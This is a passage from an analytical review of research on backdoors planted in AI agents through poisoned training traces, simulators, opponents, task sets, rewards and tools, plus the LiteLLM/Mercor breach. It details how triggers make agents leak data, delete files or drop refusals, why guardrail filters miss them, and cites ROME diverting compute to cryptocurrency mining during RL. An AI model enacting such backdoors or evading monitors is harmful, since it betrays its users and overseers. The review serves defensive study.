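The attacker's goal affects how well the backdoor stays hidden. Leaking data takes one extra step, after which the agent can finish its task. When the researchers instead taught an agent to go to the attacker's website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would soon notice.

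### Further training on clean data

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether more training would remove a backdoor, starting with TM2. They took heavily poisoned students, with poison rates of 50% on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena, and trained them again on clean examples only. On τ-Bench, attack success stayed above 90% after as many as 5,000 clean samples. On WebArena, it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data was the original dataset with the poisoned samples removed.

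These cases are harder than most developers would face, because few attackers could poison half of a dataset. The clean training on τ-Bench was also light. When it updated all the model's weights, it used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) one-tenth of that in the original training. The result shows that light clean training doesn't remove a strongly planted backdoor, but heavier training might do better.

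They then tried reinforcement learning on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding only task completion. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above its average for the same task.

| Stage | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned student | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
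| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

Task success rose by about ten points and the backdoor didn't change. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which can't discourage a leak if the agent leaks data and still completes the task. They are right about such a reward, but the experiment doesn't really test their explanation, because the trigger never appeared in the 200 tasks. The model had no occasion to leak anything, so a reward that punished leaks severely would presumably have left the backdoor intact too. Testing whether the reward matters would require training with the trigger present. Zhang's experiment came closer to this, since the attacker's tool was available throughout the reinforcement learning, and the backdoor grew stronger.

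The starting student's scores also match those of the model trained on directly poisoned data (TM1), not those of the student from the poisoned environment (TM3). That reinforcement learning would leave TM3's learned obedience equally untouched is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one.

### What content filters caught

Developers can also screen traces before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues ran their datasets through four guardrail models, language models trained to flag harmful or manipulative content. The table shows how often each one flagged poisoned samples from the compromised environments and how often it wrongly flagged clean ones.

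| Filter | WebArena: poison caught | WebArena: false alarms | τ-Bench: poison caught | τ-Bench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

AprielGuard's result on WebArena is by far the best. Whether it is good enough depends on what remains after filtering. There were 1,242 poisoned samples, and a filter that catches 69.3% of them misses 30.7%:

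$$1{,}242 \times (1 - 0.693) \approx 381$$

The paper gives 372, the number left if the catch rate is rounded to 70%. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because both numbers are well above 225, the smallest dose that had any effect in the direct-poisoning test. The researchers conclude that the remaining samples would be more than enough to compromise a model.

That conclusion is too strong. The backdoor barely worked at 225 samples and worked almost every time at 454, the next reported dose. The leftover 372 or 381 samples fall between these, and the success rate there can't be estimated reliably because the τ-Bench backdoor took effect abruptly between 80 and 100 samples. The two experiments also used different student models, triggers and amounts of clean data. The researchers could have tested their conclusion by training a student on the filtered dataset, but they report only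 the arithmetic.

In practice, a developer would probably do better than 69.3%. AprielGuard flagged about 860 poisoned samples with no false alarms, and the injected text was the same in all of them. Anyone who read a few of the flagged samples could have searched the dataset for that text and deleted the remaining poisoned samples. This works only if a person reviews what the filter flags, which an automatic pipeline may not allow.

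On τ-Bench, the filters did much worse. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most poison, but it also flagged half of the clean samples, because it reacts to personal information and customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. By the paper's count, it would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned samples, more than the 100 that gave a 97.1% success rate in the direct test. That count is probably too high, because the researchers credited a filter only if it flagged the exact turn that contained the injection, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard often flagged a different turn in the same conversation. A developer who discarded every flagged conversation would remove more of the poison, along with half of the good data. If the filter flagged poisoned conversations about as often as clean ones, roughly 100 poisoned ones would remain, in a dataset half the size.

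None of the four filters caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned data on either benchmark, and the one that caught the most, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones. This makes sense because those traces contain no injected instructions, only a bland passage of text followed by a tool call that sends data somewhere. Agents often send data to outside services for good reasons, so to detect the problem, a filter has to compare the action with the user's request and everything earlier in the run. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the poor results to filters judging each input and output in isolation.

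They also suggest that the injected text sometimes disables the filters by manipulating the guardrail model as it did the teacher. The evidence for this is thin. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none of the WebArena samples with injected text, but they caught only 0.11% and 0.99% of the directly poisoned samples. AprielGuard caught far more of the samples with injected text (69.3%) than of the directly poisoned ones (3.2%).

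Filters that run while the student is working did little better. The researchers set LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian to stop a task as soon as they detected something malicious in what the student read or did. On τ-Bench, attack success remained at 100% with either filter. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall reduced it from 91.7% to 84.6%, and Granite Guardian made no difference beyond noise.

For backdoored base models, the researchers tried a defence called Watch the Weights. It subtracts the weights before finetuning from the weights after it, finds the main directions in which training changed them, and raises an alarm when an input activates those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, so it barely distinguished attacks from normal activity. The researchers attributed this to the examples used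 to set the detector's baseline for normal activity. On τ-Bench, most of those were general tool-use samples, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. Better examples might make the detector usable, but a developer who has just downloaded someone else's model may not have any.

### Coding agents and downloaded models

A poisoned coding agent can do more harm because it runs commands on the user's own machine. Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warn about poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) in *Trained to betray* because of this danger. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured an attack of this kind in *Kerkoporta*. Bullwinkel, Minnich and a third Microsoft researcher, Giorgio Severi, worked on both, so *Kerkoporta* is probably the research behind the Microsoft post.

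The attacker in *Kerkoporta* is much more powerful than the owner of a web page, because they choose the training data and method, then publish the finished model for others to download. Syros and colleagues recorded a large Qwen model solving about 2,400 coding tasks, poisoned some of the traces, and trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on the result. Models of this size run on ordinary hardware, which makes them attractive to people who want a private coding agent. The poisoning was meant to make the agent delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or give the attacker remote access when a trigger appeared in a tool's output.

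The poison rates in the paper need converting. The researchers state a rate $\rho$ relative to the clean traces, and they added a matching clean trace for every poisoned one, so the poisoned share of all the training data is

$$p = \frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

A quoted rate of 50% therefore means a quarter of the training data.

| Quoted rate | Share of all training data | Attack success, familiar kinds of task | Attack success, unfamiliar repositories |
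|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Up to 8.3% | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 85.9–100% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 85.9–100% | 84.1–94.8% |

The bottom two rows cover both model sizes and all three malicious actions, while the top row covers only the leaking of commands. At the 10% rate, roughly 240 poisoned traces had no effect in five real open-source projects that the model hadn't seen in training. In *Malice in Agentland*, 100 or 200 poisoned samples were enough, but the main tests used tasks of the same kind as the training data. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work in whatever project the victim has open may need far more poisoned traces, probably more than an outsider could slip into a dataset unnoticed.

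The backdoor also depended on written reasoning in the poisoned traces that acknowledged the trigger before the malicious action. When Syros and colleagues removed those acknowledgements, attack success in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. The agent's final reply to the user can omit the malicious step, but a person or model monitoring the agent's reasoning would have a fair chance of catching it.

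Reinforcement learning on clean tasks again left the backdoor in place. Attack success went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. This stage was meant to repair the damage poisoning had done to the models' ordinary coding, and Syros and colleagues write that it recovered most or all of the loss. That is about right for the smaller model, which scored 42.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, before poisoning, 38.1% after it and 40.9% after reinforcement learning. The larger model fell from 54.3% to 47.4% after poisoning and scored 47.3% after reinforcement learning. It recovered only if one excludes the runs that hit the time limit, which a user would count as failures.

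A developer who downloads a poisoned checkpoint has no traces to screen, so any check has to examine the model itself. Public model hubs do little of this. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), security researchers have found model files on such hubs that run malicious code as soon as a user loads them. These attacks exploit the file format and don't depend on what the model learned. The hubs responded with safer formats and scanners that look for such code, but neither checks how a model behaves once it is running. The paper argues that no scanner could, because a hidden behaviour looks like any other ability until the trigger appears.

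That seems too pessimistic. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the same difficulty but also presents a way to scan models for backdoors. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and show distinctive internal patterns, so the scanner can look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or effect. According to AI News, it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

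An attacker who publishes a checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, a model with a dormant backdoor. It also reports that frontier agents can spot the edits, so a developer could have one inspect a downloaded model's weights before building on it.

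## Reinforcement learning with a simulator, task set or reward supplied by someone else

A developer who starts with a clean model can still end up with a compromised one after reinforcement learning, because parts of the training environment often come from other people. Robotics teams download simulators, game-playing agents practise against opponents that strangers trained, and language-model developers use public sets of maths and coding problems. Each supplier controls a different part of what the agent learns from. The evidence on how suppliers could misuse that control comes from researchers' experiments, not from known attacks.

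### Who controls which part

Researchers usually describe RL as a Markov decision process, $M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the agent can be in, $A$ is the set of actions it can take, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition probability described earlier, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for each step. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total discounted reward.

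For a language-model agent, the state is all the text in the model's context, an action is a message or a tool call, and the transition is whatever the environment sends back. The task set determines the starting states.

The value of an action combines its immediate reward with what the agent can expect afterwards:

$$Q_{\pi}(s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V_{\pi}(s')\big]$$

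Here $V_{\pi}(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$ onwards. Since $T$ and $R$ both appear in the sum, someone who controls only $T$ can make an action look better or worse by changing where it leads, without changing the developer's reward function.

Most earlier work on backdoors in RL gave the attacker much more control than the five studies in this section do, each of which restricts the attacker in a different way. According to Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, previous attacks assumed arbitrary control over rewards and pushed them far outside their normal range, so they failed once a developer enforced that range. Vyas, Caron and colleagues, in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, object that existing research assumed full access to the training pipeline, and show that an attacker with less access can insert backdoors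 through the supply chain.

| What the attacker supplies | Part of the decision process | What the attacker can't change | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulator | $T$, and how states look | The reward | Video games, simulated and real robots |
| Another agent to train against | $T$, through that agent's moves | The game's rules and the reward | Games |
| Some of the tasks | Some starting states | The scorer and the training code | Language models |
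| All tasks and the reward | Starting states and $R$ | How the model generates answers and updates | Language models |
| A tool, plus examples in an earlier training stage | Part of $T$, and the initial policy | The RL tasks, reward and training code | Language models |

### A simulator that never sees the reward

Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, and the developer's own code then computes the reward. A malicious simulator author can't read or change that reward, and may not know what task the robot is learning. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether such an author could still plant a backdoor. Their attacker can change how the simulator executes some actions and can alter superficial features of the state, such as pixel values. When the agent ignores the backdoor's trigger, the simulator produces worse results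 for it, and the developer's unaltered code then gives it a lower reward.

They proved that any optimal policy in the altered process, $M'$, takes the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger is present. They also proved that such a policy is optimal in the original process, $M$, whenever the trigger is absent. A perfectly trained agent would therefore have a backdoor that always worked, with no loss of performance on its ordinary task.

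The proofs assume that an optimal policy never chooses actions at random. This is a weak assumption, since a robot that moves at random generally falls over. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the results should usually hold even if the assumption fails in a few states, for example when two routes are equally good.

The bigger limitation is that both theorems concern optimal policies, and practical training rarely finds one. The researchers conclude that because RL algorithms are designed to seek the optimum, they will also produce the backdoor. The theorems don't establish that, so the case for a practical threat rests on the measurements, which are strong:

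| Task | Steps with the trigger | Attack success | Return, poisoned agent | Return, clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 1% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 1% | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 1% | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
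| Pacman | 0.3% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

The first three tasks are standard simulated bodies, the next two are robots with depth cameras, and the last four are Atari games. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The trigger percentages understate the tampering somewhat, because the simulator interfered with the agent's actions in a further 0.12% to 2.3% of steps. In the first three tasks, the trigger was an artificial flag added to the state, which a developer would probably notice. The camera and Atari tasks used visual triggers, and the attack worked about as well there.

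Rathbun and colleagues then put the Intersection and Waiter policies on physical robots. When the trigger was in view, one robot drove into another at a crossing, and the other spun round and dropped the ball it was carrying. The paper lists these tasks under "Real World Environments", but the success rates above come from simulation. For the physical robots, the researchers provide videos and the speeds recorded in two runs per task. These results show that the backdoor can still work after the policy is moved to a real robot, but they don't measure how often.

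The researchers know of no defence that applies directly. Existing detectors need clean data to compare against, and here the only source of data is the malicious simulator. Robotics developers also deliberately add random disturbances to their simulators so that policies cope with the real world, and tampering can look like one of these disturbances. The researchers recommend open-source or in-house simulators because developers can inspect the code. Another possible check is to replay logged actions through a trusted copy of the simulator. This should expose mismatches, because the attack leaves the physics alone and changes only which action the simulator carries out. The check requires a trusted copy, and the researchers didn't test it.

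### An opponent that someone else trained

Developers often train an agent against other agents, and downloading one is quicker than training one. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker supplies such an agent and does nothing except play legal moves. This gives the attacker less direct control than a simulator would, but the other agent's moves are still part of the victim's environment. If $\mu(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the supplied agent makes move $b$, and $G$ is the honest rule of the game, the victim faces

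$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \mu(b \mid s)\, G(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

Checking the game's code would show nothing wrong, because $G$ is unchanged and the attacker acts only through $\mu$.

The main result in *Fox in the Henhouse* is that corrupting 3% of the training data led to attack success above 90% and cut the victim's return by 80%. The original 2025 abstract could be read as describing typical performance, but the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes the success rate above 90% as a "peak", so success was presumably lower in some settings.

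The 3% is the share of the training experience that the supplied agent corrupted, while the 80% refers to the fall in returns after training, when the trigger activates the backdoor. The attacker must therefore also be present after training. This is plausible in a competitive game, where the attacker can be the next opponent, but less so for a robot in a private warehouse.

### Poisoned tasks with a correct scorer

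Many language models now learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer against a known solution. This seems safer than relying on human ratings or a second model, because flattery can't affect a comparison of two numbers, but the program scores only the final answer and ignores everything else the model writes.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or coding tasks to create a jailbreak backdoor, which lets a trigger switch off the model's refusals. Each poisoned prompt combines a legitimate question with a harmful request, arranged so that a model that refuses the request also loses the reward for the question. Training then favours compliance when the trigger is present. The attacker doesn't alter the scorer, which grades every answer correctly,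 and doesn't need to know which model the developer is training.

The table gives attack success for the maths tasks. Results for science and code were similar.

| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
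| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

The poisoned models did as well at maths as the clean ones, to within 1.4 points, so ordinary test scores would reveal nothing.

Across all five models and three kinds of task, the average success rate rose from 14% before any training to 69% after poisoned training. This 55-point rise is large, but smaller than Guo and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73%. A prompt also counts as a success if any one of eight attempts produces a harmful answer.

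Some of the rise comes from the trigger itself, which works as a weak jailbreak even on unpoisoned models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the "before" figure matches its average score without the trigger. With the trigger, the unpoisoned model averaged 23.5% on three safety benchmarks and the poisoned one averaged 65.2%, so training accounts for about 42 points of the increase in that model.

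Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned prompts fixed, and attack success changed little. Boisvert and colleagues found that a small number of poisoned traces was also enough for an attack to succeed in supervised training.

Backdoors planted through RL spread to unfamiliar requests more than those planted through supervised training. With 200 poisoned samples each, the supervised model was more vulnerable than the RL model on the familiar kind of request (78.8% against 68.9%), but less vulnerable on unfamiliar agent and coding requests (38.9% against 81.9%). Two backdoor defences cut the supervised model's rate to below 30% but left the RL model's at 57% or more. Guo and colleagues attribute this to RL changing the model's general policy, whereas supervised training makes it memorise particular prompt-response pairs. They may be right,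 but the two models also had very different triggers, one a single word and the other a long set of instructions.

They also tried the attack on a small reasoning model, to see whether longer reasoning would lead it to refuse. The attack reached 84.2%. They report that longer reasoning "amplifies" the attack, but the figure rose only from 83% with the shortest reasoning to 87% with the longest, which could easily be noise.

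Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the long trigger is the attack's main weakness. The four defences they tested all work on the trained model or on its inputs and outputs during use, and none screens the training tasks. Requests for harmful help don't belong in a set of maths problems, so a filter that checked every task before training might well have caught these 200. A few thousand tasks is a manageable number to check.

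### A customer who supplies the reward

*Bait* covers an attack in which customers of a paid RL service use their control over the tasks and the reward to remove a model's safety training. The attack needs no trigger, because the customer wants the harmful model for their own use and the provider is the victim. A model could also lose its safety training by accident, if a badly designed reward favoured harmful answers.

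The researchers carried out the attack on Tinker, a commercial training service, and put the cost at as little as $20. They supplied harmful requests and a reward that favoured harmful answers, and used them to train OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The model's harmfulness, as scored by a judge model, rose from 5.3 to 53.0 on one safety benchmark, from 0.2 to 67.7 on another and from 0.3 to 79.2 on a third. The researchers deleted the trained model afterwards. This was a controlled experiment on a live service, and the paper doesn't report any customer doing the same.

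The provider can't see the reward function, but it can see the scores that come back. The defence, also called Bait, uses those scores to probe the function. For each task, the model normally produces a group of answers for the customer's environment to score. The provider secretly replaces a few of them with plainly harmful answers from a separate model and compares the average scores:

$$\delta = \text{mean reward of planted answers} - \text{mean reward of the model's own answers}$$

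A legitimate reward function should score the planted answers lower. If $\delta$ is zero or positive, the provider treats the reward as harmful and reverses the sign of every score in the group, so training pushes the model away from whatever the customer was rewarding. The provider leaves the planted answers out of the update.

The researchers tested this on their own system because Tinker doesn't let customers alter the steps the provider controls. One task in five was harmful, and the rest came from an ordinary agent task. The table shows the effect on harmfulness and on success at the ordinary task.

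| Ordinary task | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, with Bait | Task success, undefended | Task success, with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints (a number puzzle) | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| AlfWorld (household tasks in text) | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

On the puzzle task, the defence kept the model close to its original score of 6.75. It was less reliable on the other two tasks, where results varied by 11.5 and 14 points between training runs. Larger models were also harder to corrupt. Without any defence, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 37.1, while an 8-billion-parameter model reached only 11.2.

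Bait missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups, but early in training it wrongly flagged as many as 75% of the harmless ones. These false alarms did little damage. At first the model fails the ordinary task every time, so every answer scores zero, $\delta$ is zero and Bait flags the group, but reversing the sign of zeros changes nothing. False alarms become rarer as the model improves.

A customer who knows about the defence could try to spot the planted answers and mark them down. When the researchers tested this, the share of harmful groups that escaped detection rose to about 31%, but the model still didn't become much more harmful. The customer can identify planted answers only by their high scores, and the model's own harmful answers also score highly, so marking down the planted answers also removes the reward for the harmful ones. The adapted attack worked better with one planted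 answer per group instead of six, reaching a harmful score of 13.7.

The paper also gives a mathematical limit on the chance of missing a harmful group:

$$p \leq 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon, G - \varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group, $\varepsilon$ the number of planted answers, $\beta$ the expected value of $\delta$ and $C$ the maximum reward. The bound is much weaker than it looks. With the paper's settings of 6 planted answers in a group of 24, it can't fall below about 10%, even if the planted answers always get the maximum reward and the others always get nothing. If the gap between their rewards is 70% of the maximum, the bound is 46%. The measured miss rate is better evidence for the defence than the theorem is.

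The defense adds only about 4% to the time per training step, but it uses 47% more GPU memory because the provider has to keep a second model running. In these tests, the same model supplied the attacker's reward and judged the results, so the undefended models' harmfulness scores may partly reflect training to score well with that particular judge.

Bait answers catch only rewards that prefer openly harmful text. The scorer in Guo's experiment would probably pass this test, because it checks the final answer and gives no credit for harmfulness. A reward that encouraged an agent to send data to the wrong server might also pass, unless the provider had planted answers that did so.

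### A tool that raises the reward

In the experiment that Lai, Carlini and colleagues report in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, RL on clean tasks made a model call an attacker's tool far more often, after an earlier training stage had planted the habit. The reason lies in how GRPO measures whether an attempt did better than average. Attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

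and the larger the advantage, the more strongly training favours that attempt. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a hard question, and only the one that calls the tool gets it right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the call gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. One lucky call therefore receives a strong push. On Qwen3-8B, the measured call rate stayed at 0% for the first 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300.

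In one run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97%, mostly because the model learned to get answers from someone else. Its call rate rose from 2% to 97% over the same run. A developer watching only the scores would think the training was going well.

For the attack to work, the attacker must poison an earlier training stage and keep a server running throughout RL. The RL tasks must come from a public dataset and partly resemble the poisoned examples. The training environment must also allow outbound network access, because otherwise the calls fail and earn no reward. This makes the attack one of the clearest arguments for limiting such access. As evidence that outbound access is common, the paper cites Alibaba's ROME agent, which opened an outbound tunnel and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency during RL. Alerts from a cloud firewall revealed the activity after the company's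 training monitors missed it.

The tool's answers must also be more accurate than the model's. In the experiment, the tool had stored answers to every training and test question, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, as a fallback. An attacker targeting a frontier model trained on a private set of tasks would have neither the stored answers nor a stronger model, so RL would not teach the model to favour the tool.

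Amplification also failed when the initial backdoor was too weak. In a second Qwen model with fewer poisoned examples, 600 steps of the same RL had no effect. The number of examples needed is unclear because the paper gives the lower rate as 2% but also puts the poisoned share at under 1% in all its experiments. A backdoor designed to call the tool only when a trigger was present needed far fewer examples, 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. After RL, Haiku called the tool on about 73% of held-out prompts with the trigger and 7% of those without it.

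The tool's answers could also change the model permanently. When the tool added insecure code to its correct answers, Qwen copied the code into its replies and RL reinforced the whole reply. By the end of training, the model wrote insecure code in 72% of held-out programming tasks, up from 6%, even when it didn't call the tool. A control model that had never learned to call the tool stayed at 2%. The effect was much weaker in a larger Nemotron model, which rose from 12% to at most 22%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy product recommendations from the tool, on the grounds that someone was trying to make it advertise.

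Standard safety filters missed the calls. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, but none of the 13 was a call to the tool. A language model told to look for unauthorised requests flagged 22 responses, only one of them correctly. A list of the servers the agent had contacted would probably have been more useful than either.

### How far the results from games carry over

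The theorems in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* cover any decision process that meets the assumption, not only robots. Language-model agents should meet it, since a model that produced random text would certainly do badly. In principle, the owner of a tool or a simulated website could therefore plant a backdoor in a language-model agent without access to the reward.

RL can only reinforce behaviour the agent tries, so the attacker has to get the agent to discover it. An Atari game has at most 18 possible actions, and the agents in the simulator study trained for 10 to 40 million steps, so each agent tried the attacker's action many times by chance. A language model's action can be hundreds of words long, so the model would practically never send a particular command to a particular server by chance. This is why the tool attack needed poisoned examples beforehand and failed when there were too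 few. Guo and colleagues faced a similar problem and selected prompts on which other models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Without their selection steps, the attack was much weaker.

The success rates above 90% from games are therefore a poor guide to language models, but an attacker can still steer a language model's training through transitions alone. The tool experiment is an example, since the tool's replies are transitions and the attacker never altered the reward.

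Language-model agents also train with other agents, such as the models that play customers in τ-Bench, and a developer might download one of those as readily as a game opponent. A malicious one could influence the agent through ordinary conversation, with no change to the tools or the scorer. *Fox in the Henhouse* tested only games, so whether this attack would work on language-model agents remains a guess.

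## The LiteLLM package compromise and the breach at Mercor

In March 2026, criminals carried out a real supplier attack, unlike the experiments in the last two sections. They put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a free Python package that connects programs to many companies' AI models. One of the firms affected was Mercor, which sells training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Some of that data is for reinforcement learning, so an intruder at Mercor might be able to reach the tasks and rewards that agents learn from. So far, only theft has been reported at Mercor.

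### From a security scanner to PyPI

The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner that many projects run automatically to check their software for known flaws. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had already suffered a break-in and hadn't fully replaced the exposed credentials, so the attackers still had access. On 19 March, according to The Hacker News (2026), they published a malicious release of Trivy and moved 76 of the 77 version tags on one of its components to malicious code. Projects that used one of those tags to get an old, trusted version got the attackers' code instead.

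LiteLLM's build system, which tests and publishes each new version, ran the scanner Trivy as one step. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), list three weaknesses in that system in *Security Townhall Updates*. The system didn't restrict Trivy to a known version, it ran every step in one shared space, and it kept long-lived publishing passwords where any step could read them. Dholakia and Jaff believe the compromised scanner read the passwords and sent them to the attackers.

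On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. CloudSEK (2026), a security company, wrote that LiteLLM's build system produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) instead describes a direct upload that bypassed the build system, and the official advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), also traces the uploads to an exposed token (a password for programs). The evidence better supports a direct upload, since neither version had a matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code. CloudSEK later said the accounts describe different stages of one attack, which is hard to reconcile with its original claim. LiteLLM's public source stayed clean, so anyone who reviewed it before using the package would have found no sign of the attack.

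The malicious code searched for cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys, and API keys for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent what it found to the attackers. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM.

An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI company, discovered the attack when a laptop froze. A code editor had started an MCP tool server that depended on LiteLLM, which triggered an automatic download six minutes after the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8. According to the log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a bug made the malware keep launching copies of itself until about 11,000 processes were running. Without the bug, the attack would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. The engineer asked Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to investigate, and it first attributed the freeze to its own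 runaway processes.

### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, and many news reports repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks installation. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and the other evidence supports its figure.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
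| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 11:58 | FutureSearch's engineer downloads a fresh copy from PyPI and emails PyPI's security team |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the packages |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM have deleted them |

The 13:11 time is the first upload time plus the 2 hours and 32 minutes PyPI gives. PyPI also says the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58, the same time the engineer sent the email. Someone could still download the package at 11:58, so it hadn't disappeared by 11:20. A later article, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, puts the quarantine at 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload, but this contradicts the company's own log.

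The download counts also fit a 152-minute window better than a 40-minute one. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 152 minutes, that is about 780 a minute, a little under half of LiteLLM's usual rate of roughly 1,700 for all versions combined. Over 40 minutes, it would be almost 3,000 a minute, far above the usual rate.

LiteLLM's account and the upload time on PyPI both date the compromise to 24 March, although The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March. Anyone who looked for installations on the wrong date, or only in the first 40 minutes, could have missed an infected machine. LiteLLM's advice to suspect any installation up to 16:00 avoids the second problem.

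Neither source gives the number of machines that ran the malicious code. Download counts overstate it because automated build systems download the same package many times. FutureSearch assumes that each of the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 through pip, the standard Python installer, ran the malware. That assumption is too strong, since people can download a package without installing it, as FutureSearch's own engineer did to inspect one. FutureSearch's figures on dependencies are more useful. Of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency, 88% allowed the malicious versions, so many people could have received one without asking for LiteLLM. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because it fixes its dependencies to exact versions.

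### What the thieves took from Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. By 1 April, it had confirmed a breach, and the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called the company the first organisation to officially acknowledge being hit by the campaign. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said Mercor was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. How the intruders got from the malicious package to Mercor's files isn't public.

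A different gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and a user database. Security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. The Next Web writes that Mercor itself found about four terabytes exposed, but it attributes the breakdown of that data to court filings and the hackers' own claims. Lapsus$ published samples, and Nolan describes what appeared to be internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples are reasonable evidence of a theft but little evidence of its size.

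Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June. It wrote that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraud. A lawsuit against the company alleges that the breach, in which some people's identity documents leaked, exposed more than 40,000 people. Both descriptions of the scale may be true, since 40,000 is about 0.8% of five million.

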